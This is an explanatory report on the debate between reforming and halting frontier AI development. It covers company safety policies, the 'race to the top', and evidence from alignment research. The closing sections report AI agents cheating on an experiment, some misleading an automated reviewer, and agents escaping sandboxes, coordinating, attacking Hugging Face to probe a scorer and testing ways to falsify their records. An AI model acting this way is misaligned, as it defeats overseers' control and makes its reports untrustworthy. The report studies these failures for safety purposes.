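# Reforming AI development or halting it: the competing strategies for reducing AI risk

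## What are the two sides arguing about?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build AI systems that write software, carry out research and work for long stretches with little supervision. Many leaders of these companies and many of their critics agree that later systems could do catastrophic harm, but they disagree about the remedy. One camp favours institutional reform, in which development continues while companies and governments change how they build, test and oversee AI. The other camp wants an enforced halt to development. The dispute had gone on for several years before it entered mainstream politics in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace and two members of the US Congress proposed a ban.

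### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" refers both to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and to the work of building more capable ones. Proposals to slow or stop AI mostly concern that work. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a government could ban more powerful models tomorrow and people would still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today.

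Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. A frontier model needs an enormous number of specialised chips working together in data centres, and those chips come from a narrow supply chain, so *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats compute as a significant source of leverage for restraining AI development.

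Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that does not is misaligned. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with human involvement ranging from substantial to none. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI has claimed that its AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, which is far along that range but still short of full automation.

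Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all intellectual tasks, but the exact wording matters in a law banning it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed such a ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill's definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), drawing on a summary of the bill, gives a lower threshold: a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A ban based on matching human performance would cover systems earlier than one based on exceeding it, perhaps by years.

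### Theories of change and theories of victory

A theory of change explains, step by step, how an action should lead to a desired result. It has five parts: a goal, the actors who are meant to achieve it, the levers they can use, the causal steps from lever to goal, and the assumptions each step needs. Arguments are mostly about the assumptions, because two people can share a goal and still disagree about a single assumption the plan depends on.

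Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the phrase for the reasoning that led him to found the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several mechanisms, one of which works through hiring. The goal is to lower the risk from every company's AI, not only Anthropic's. The actors are Anthropic, its competitors and the engineers they all want to employ. Anthropic's lever is its reputation for some responsible practice. An engineer accepts Anthropic's offer because of that practice and gives this reason to the companies he or she turned down. Those companies become interested in the practice and adopt it, which lowers risk across the industry.

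Amodei reports that he has seen the middle of this chain happen "almost without fail", but its beginning and end rest on assumptions. Engineers must care enough about the practice to choose an employer because of it. Competitors must adopt the practice itself, even though a new page on a recruitment website would satisfy some candidates. The benefit must also outweigh the effect of Anthropic speeding up the field by competing at the front of it, a tension Amodei concedes.

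Plans to stop AI have the same parts. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a path to a pause in which public distrust of AI grows, worries about jobs make it a political issue, and politicians respond with rules that slow or stop the development of advanced systems. The actors are voters and politicians, and the lever is elections. The doubtful assumption is that rules written in response to worries about jobs will also restrict frontier research.

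A theory of victory, a term from military strategy, combines a desired end state with a route to it. It is harder to provide than a theory of change because it requires describing a world in which the danger is over, or at least over for long enough to plan what comes next. Advocates of a halt have a simple end state, in which governments have agreed on a limit to AI capability and control the compute, so nobody anywhere builds AI beyond that limit. Their difficulty is how to get there. Reformers tend to have the opposite problem. They can list next steps in detail, such as audits, outside evaluators and safety tests, but have much less to offer on the end state. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which leaves open how anyone would establish that the risks were that small.

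### From full speed to a permanent ban

The debate includes seven positions, which can be ordered from least restraint to most, though people speak of reform and halting as if these were the only choices.

The first position is to continue at full speed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, comes close to it in Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, where he argues that market forces suffice and that AI needs no new laws. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argues more sharply that if the companies fear superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it, as the reporters Huang and Isaac record in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Hardly anyone holds the position without exceptions. In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Jensen Huang tells companies to run as fast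 as they can, but to stop and get it right if a product seems out of control.

Another approach is to reform AI development without slowing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that each company already has enough reason to make its own models safe, because it faces liability for harm and customers will prefer agents they can trust. He rejects a coordinated slowdown, though Mint reports that Meta delayed its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Other reforms would add outside checks. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body to design tests, and Elon Musk has suggested that competitors examine one another's models for a week or two before release. Both men also endorse a slower pace, so supporting these checks doesn't rule out supporting a slowdown.

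A third group would pause only if tests show danger. Rodriguez compares the idea to a rule that lets a skyscraper's builder work at full speed but requires proof that the building is safe before adding floors. A developer whose model became dangerously good at hacking, for example, would have to show that it could control the model before making it more powerful. A company with good evidence would lose almost no time. However, the approach depends entirely on the tests, and by the time they show that a model is dangerous, the model already exists and can be stolen. One of the two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* follows this pattern, requiring proof of adequate safeguards to pass each capability threshold.

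Pacing goes further, because it applies before anyone has found a danger. It means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Governments could cap the compute that a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap slowly. Rodriguez likens this to rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly made a similar efficiency gain in AI in early 2025.

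The remaining three positions all involve stopping. A pause stops frontier development for a set time or until developers or governments meet stated conditions. A halt is an enforced stop with no fixed end date. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for building the capacity to impose a halt, and they judge the other options they examine to be unacceptably dangerous. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI. A ban makes the stop permanent for some class of systems. The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

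These labels are easily misapplied in public debate. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic as "halting development" of its most advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first main stage of training, for one new model, which counts as pacing on the scale above.

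### The outcome and the route

"Reform or halt" combines the question of what should happen to frontier development with the question of where someone who wants that outcome should apply pressure. Answering the first does not settle the second. Campaigners call work from within companies and governments the inside game, and public pressure on them the outside game.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill while still working there. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Jacob Coxon shared much of their alarm but resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He made his case in public posts that, according to Mint, drew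 more than 100 million views. Two people who still worked at Anthropic replied in agreement.

Amodei combines the routes, running a frontier company while urging Congress in his essays to regulate it. People who worry about AI have also argued over which route to take. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how the more technocratic parts of the safety community long hesitated over whether to talk to figures such as Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, and whether a mass movement would help or be destructive.

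The two sides are closer in principle than their slogans suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that some circumstances would justify stopping. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI declares that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. Both companies deny that those circumstances have arrived, and they have so far kept much of that judgement to themselves. Amodei also argues that a stop is infeasible and undesirable in any case, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe development is possible. Casar disputes this conclusion. Within hours of Amodei's essay of 30 November, he repeated his call to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*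 (2026). Much of the disagreement is about whether careful development can work in time, who gets to decide that it cannot, and whether anyone could enforce a stop.

### Which harms, and which strategies answer them

People also talk past one another because they fear different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei names loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Barnett and Scher share the first two concerns and add war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime uses AI to make its rule permanent. In the speech covered by Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders discusses jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy before extinction. For neighbours of data centres, the concern is higher local energy costs, which some people blame on the centres'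 electricity use, as Bowden notes in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly recommends finding out where a risk comes from and choosing an intervention that fits the structure of the harm. This advice gives mixed results for both camps when applied to the five harms raised most often.

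| Harm | Reform and pacing | Pause, halt or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Testing, monitoring and more time for alignment research; fails if tests miss the danger | Prevents more capable systems if enforcement works; leaves existing ones in place |
| Misuse | Safeguards inside models and limits on who may use them | Denies criminals stronger tools; current models remain available |
| Job loss | Safety tests do nothing for it; a slower pace gives workers time to adjust | Limits further automation; firms can still adopt today's models |
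| Concentrated power | Taxes, regulation and outside oversight of large developers | Stops the leaders pulling further ahead; may hand great power to whoever enforces it |
| Local costs of data centres | Planning and energy rules | Little direct effect, unless it also limits construction |

Concern about concentrated power is the hardest to assign to either side of the debate between reform and halting. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction and fears instead that a handful of companies will wield extremely powerful AI over a weakened public. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause and also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, since if the creators are the danger, a system that obeys them perfectly makes things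 worse. But *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would also concentrate power and centralise development.

Sanders told the Senate that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to restrict or suspend new data-centre construction. Those votes are good evidence that people do not want the buildings nearby, but weak evidence about superintelligence, since a developer rejected by one town can build in another. Sun nonetheless thinks that anger over data centres and the fears of safety researchers came together in 2026, giving the researchers a much larger audience than they had found alone.

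### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls for a six-month pause in an open letter. Musk is among its backers, as TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) recalls.
- **December 2025:** Sanders calls for a pause, citing job losses.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
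- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree with its call for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*
- **23 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar unveil their bill (MeriTalk dates its introduction to 3 September).
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei proposes five principles for US legislation. Hours later OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
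- **2 December 2026:** Sanders tells the Senate that AI is a "national emergency" and asks Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

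## Can one careful company make its competitors safer?

The leadership theory of change is the claim that a careful developer at the front of the field can lead its competitors to become safer. Anthropic depends on this claim more than any other company, because it builds the technology it warns about. Amodei writes that he founded the company believing it could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be otherwise.

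Amodei calls the process a "race to the top", meaning competition in which companies match one another's safety practices. As his November 2026 essay explains it, Anthropic is supposed to show by example that responsible practices are possible, and "market-like forces" then push other companies to adopt them. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because they work without central direction and often without anyone mentioning them. He rejects a common reading of "race to the top", that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

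### How the example is supposed to spread

The most direct way is to publish research. Anthropic develops a safety technique and publishes it, and competitors adopt it because copying is cheaper than inventing. One example is classifiers against biological weapons, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) reports that it built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its own rules, and that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Competitors need little goodwill to copy a technique, but they are more likely to copy one that is cheap to run. A safeguard that made a model much slower or less useful would presumably spread less easily.

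Amodei says that recruits tell the companies they turned down what drew them to Anthropic, and that companies then adopt those practices. His evidence is his own experience with thousands of candidates, and he names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the effects are usually good but doubts that candidates' stated reasons are reliable. Candidates know that Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may praise a practice whether or not they care about it, which gives the rejected company a false impression of what engineers want.

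Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers and the media, saying a similar dynamic "sometimes" operates there. A bank might choose the AI supplier with better safeguards, and the losing supplier might then improve its own. But Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. The theory therefore works only if safety matters more to customers and recruits than having the most capable model.

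Published risk analysis can make competitors safer by informing governments and the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. Better-informed officials can write better rules, which bind careless companies too. Mowshowitz values such reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the company or alarm everyone else. But he expects that any company could game a legal duty to write them, since a report's quality depends on its authors' willingness to respect the spirit of the exercise.

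Amodei believes that a leading company can do more to make its competitors safer, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still start a race to the top, though a less powerful one.

### The spread of safety policies

Frontier safety policies are the best available test of the theory, because they are public and dated. In each policy, a developer commits to having particular safeguards in place if a model has particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first one, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It developed the policy with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Anthropic said it hoped other companies would follow, and it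 reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The increase from one to twelve in just over two years fits the theory, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. At an international summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. Some of the twelve may have acted because of that promise, regardless of what their recruits thought of Anthropic. Anthropic's policy may also have influenced the promise, so the two causes are hard to separate.

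The spread then stalled. METR counted twelve companies in March 2025 and twelve again nine months later. Zhang and colleagues note that eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul promise, including all three Chinese signatories, had not kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the eight as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework concerns AI that runs on devices. Anthropic's reputation among engineers probably has little influence on companies that recruit in other countries and sell to other customers.

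A faster case of matching came in September 2026. Soon after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's), Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

### The quality of the policies

A company can match a competitor's policy in name and leave out everything burdensome, so the count of twelve is weak evidence of safety. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, examined what the twelve policies commit their companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum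 risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

Each policy received a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion. Zero meant the company had not mentioned the matter, 50 that it had a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 that its approach was exemplary. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies.

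| Dimension | What it covers | Highest-scoring company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they lead to harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
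| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, what the company discloses | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8. The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and point out that other industries had decades to reach it.

The peer ceiling is more informative about the race to the top. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every leading practice already in use would score 54 percent. If companies had been matching one another closely, their scores would be near that figure, but the median is a third of it. Most companies adopted the idea of having a policy without adopting the strongest provisions in their competitors' policies.

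The gap is widest in governance, which is also Anthropic's strongest dimension. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median was zero. Three other companies mentioned a similar role without details. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Other industries have long used both practices, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why Anthropic's competitors left them out.

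The scores have weaknesses as a measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual published summary of tests, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. A company could also score well for setting a capability threshold that was too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The peer ceiling is probably somewhat inflated too, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours the scorers' most generous judgements. These problems make small differences in rank unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why the median is so far below the ceiling.

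One round of scoring cannot show whether the policies are getting better or worse. SaferAI's earlier ratings covered a wider set of documents, so the scores can't be compared directly. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. xAI had included specific capability thresholds in a draft, Grok 4's performance on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final version of August 2025 left them out.

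### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its safety policy when it adopted version 3.0. The company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The original wording, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when the company's progress outruns its ability to comply.

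Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

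Anthropic gave further reasons in the announcement. It had expected its capability thresholds to produce clear warnings that it could take to governments and competitors. But its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Federal action had also been slow, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

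The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One example is its treatment of AI that can dramatically accelerate AI research, which Anthropic defines for now as a model able to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more able to cause catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and published reports with outside review. These commitments are mostly to work towards the result it recommends for the industry, not to achieve it, and the company adds that it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

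How serious a retreat this was depends on how firm the old promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions expressly allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means the original pledge set competitors a weaker example than most readers supposed. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who worried that giving up clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk grows gradually and no single moment forces a decision. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May.

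According to Rodriguez, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. She attributes the change to commercial pressure, since no company wants to slow down first even if all of them agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. This is her explanation, not OpenAI's, but it closely resembles the reasoning Anthropic gave in 2026.

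OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor behaves badly. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has also promised to follow its stricter industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, which gives those developers a reason to adopt them. But under both arrangements the competitors' conduct determines what the leader does, while the leadership theory needs the leader to change what its competitors do.

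Companies seem to follow a competitor's safety example when doing so is inexpensive. Anthropic describes the costs of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as reasonable, and other companies introduced similar classifiers. Stopping a training run while competitors continue is far more expensive. There is no sign that Anthropic's pledge led its main competitors to make an equally firm one, and Anthropic gave it up before having to carry it out. This is strong evidence against relying on example for decisions that would make a company fall behind, though it doesn't refute the theory for ordinary safeguards.

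### Should a company have this role?

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to the whole arrangement. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied to Amodei's September essay five days after it appeared. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. The company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November.

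On this view, the leading company's incentives matter more than its good intentions. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, and supports government rules only where they would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather public authorities enforced the law against AI companies and held them liable for harm. He cites Lina Khan, who has argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could be much more aggressive.

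Karpf's claim that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself is too strong. In his November essay, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a passage Mowshowitz quotes. He wants a federal law to serve mainly as a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas and existing liability for harm left intact. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also argues only legislation can secure compliance across the industry. In September, he had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

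The charge of self-interest is harder to settle. A company that wanted rules to burden its competitors would adopt a practice and then ask the government to require it of everyone, but so would a company sincerely following the leadership theory. The resemblance between Anthropic's proposals and its practices therefore fits both accounts. Proposals that go beyond its practices are better evidence of sincerity. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. A law on those terms would make Anthropic wait longer than it does now. But the shorter wait also supports Karpf's point about incentives, since Anthropic is again doing less alone than it thinks necessary for everyone.

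### Two races at once

Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top exists, but argues that it also speeds up the race towards superintelligence. Anthropic has to build models at the front of the field to have its full influence. Its competitors may copy its safety practices, but they also work faster to avoid falling behind. Mowshowitz doesn't think the safety gains justify the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can start a race to the top from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

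Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy. He writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, though he admits to many mistakes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an example he gave on X in October, that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

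An invented example shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and that Anthropic, by setting an example, makes the industry more careful and cuts the risk to 15 percent. Its entry into the race also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety research and adds *c* percentage points. The strategy reduces the total risk only if *c* is less than 5. The risk ends at 17 percent if the lost time adds 2 points, but at 23 percent if it adds 8, which is higher than it would have been without Anthropic even though every competitor became more careful.

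Mowshowitz's first complaint amounts to saying the cut is much smaller than 5 points. If it were only 1 point, almost any acceleration would cancel it. His remark about second place calls for comparing leading with following closely behind the leader. Suppose the risk is 20 percent without Anthropic, 18 percent if it follows (a cut of 3 points and an increase of 1), and 19 percent if it leads (a cut of 5 and an increase of 4). Leading would then be better than not existing but worse than following. Amodei's defence of the company's record mostly addresses whether Anthropic should exist, not whether it should lead.

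Nobody can observe the level of risk or any reduction due to Anthropic. Measuring the reduction would require comparing our world with one without Anthropic, where OpenAI might have written a safety policy anyway and governments might still have asked for one in Seoul. Years without a disaster would also barely help distinguish a 20 percent risk of catastrophe from a 15 percent risk, because in both cases the catastrophe most likely won't happen.

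The harm from lost time is just as hard to measure. It depends on how much faster OpenAI, Google and the rest moved because Anthropic was competing with them, and on what researchers would have done with the extra months. Amodei himself argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, acceleration did little harm in Anthropic's early years but does a great deal today, so the company's practices could have been justified in 2023 and no longer be justified in 2026, even if they haven't changed.

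## Can careful engineering and management make the risk small enough?

The operational theory of change is the claim that developers can make the risk acceptably small by building, testing and running AI systems carefully. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers do, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether a criminal can build a biological weapon with a model's help depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well people can examine its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

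Few people dispute that developers' choices change the risk, and Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make it much worse. Amodei makes a far stronger claim, that the right choices can make it very small. The risk could depend on developers' choices and still be large when they choose well, just as some operations remain dangerous even when the best surgeons perform them.

### What has to go right

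Training has to give the model the aims its developer intended. A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended route to a high score, such as looking up the answers, and training reinforces that behavior. Inspection, the study of a model's internal computations, has to be reliable enough that a dangerous model doesn't look safe. Tests have to include the situations that matter, and the model has to behave the same way during tests as in real use.

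Monitoring covers a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It helps only if the monitor is running, the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and somebody responds in time. Security has to keep a model inside its test environment even when it tries to escape, and prevent thieves from copying it. The company also has to recognise warning signs and hold a model back even when doing so costs money.

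None of these safeguards has to be perfect, because one can catch what another misses. Suppose three of them each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one action in a thousand. But if whatever gets past one also gets past the others, the three together will miss one in ten. The theory therefore depends on safeguards that fail for different reasons.

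### AI agents as alignment researchers

The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small, freely available models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief).

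Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received the model's scores on three to five standard tests (benchmarks). It then shared the result so the other agents could build on it. The rules forbade agents to use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also discarded any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities, and they kept one more benchmark secret from the agents.

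They measured success as the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40 to 85 on a test with a perfect score of 100 has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 percent. Chen and colleagues combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark showed no improvement.

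According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their leading methods also improved scores on the secret benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

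For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Computing for the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

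This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 percent. But the best agent method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human idea.

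Another test was closer to what a frontier company would need. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic presents this as a weaker model aligning a stronger one, but the two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability.

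The experiment shows that AI agents can reduce known, measurable failures quickly and cheaply. Chen and colleagues don't claim more than that. Their measures are proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

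Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

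*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that remains even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Agents could produce convincing work containing systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and the developer would then be confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues accept the point. They chose failures with benchmarks partly so that fixes could be judged by a score rather than by somebody's open-ended judgement.

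### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from OpenAI's own tests in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using the ExploitGym benchmark, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access or any approved way to contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got around both restrictions through an internal software service that the sandboxes shared.

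About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had been given impossible tasks. They already had the hidden data but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, agents ran small tests of a technique for falsifying those records.

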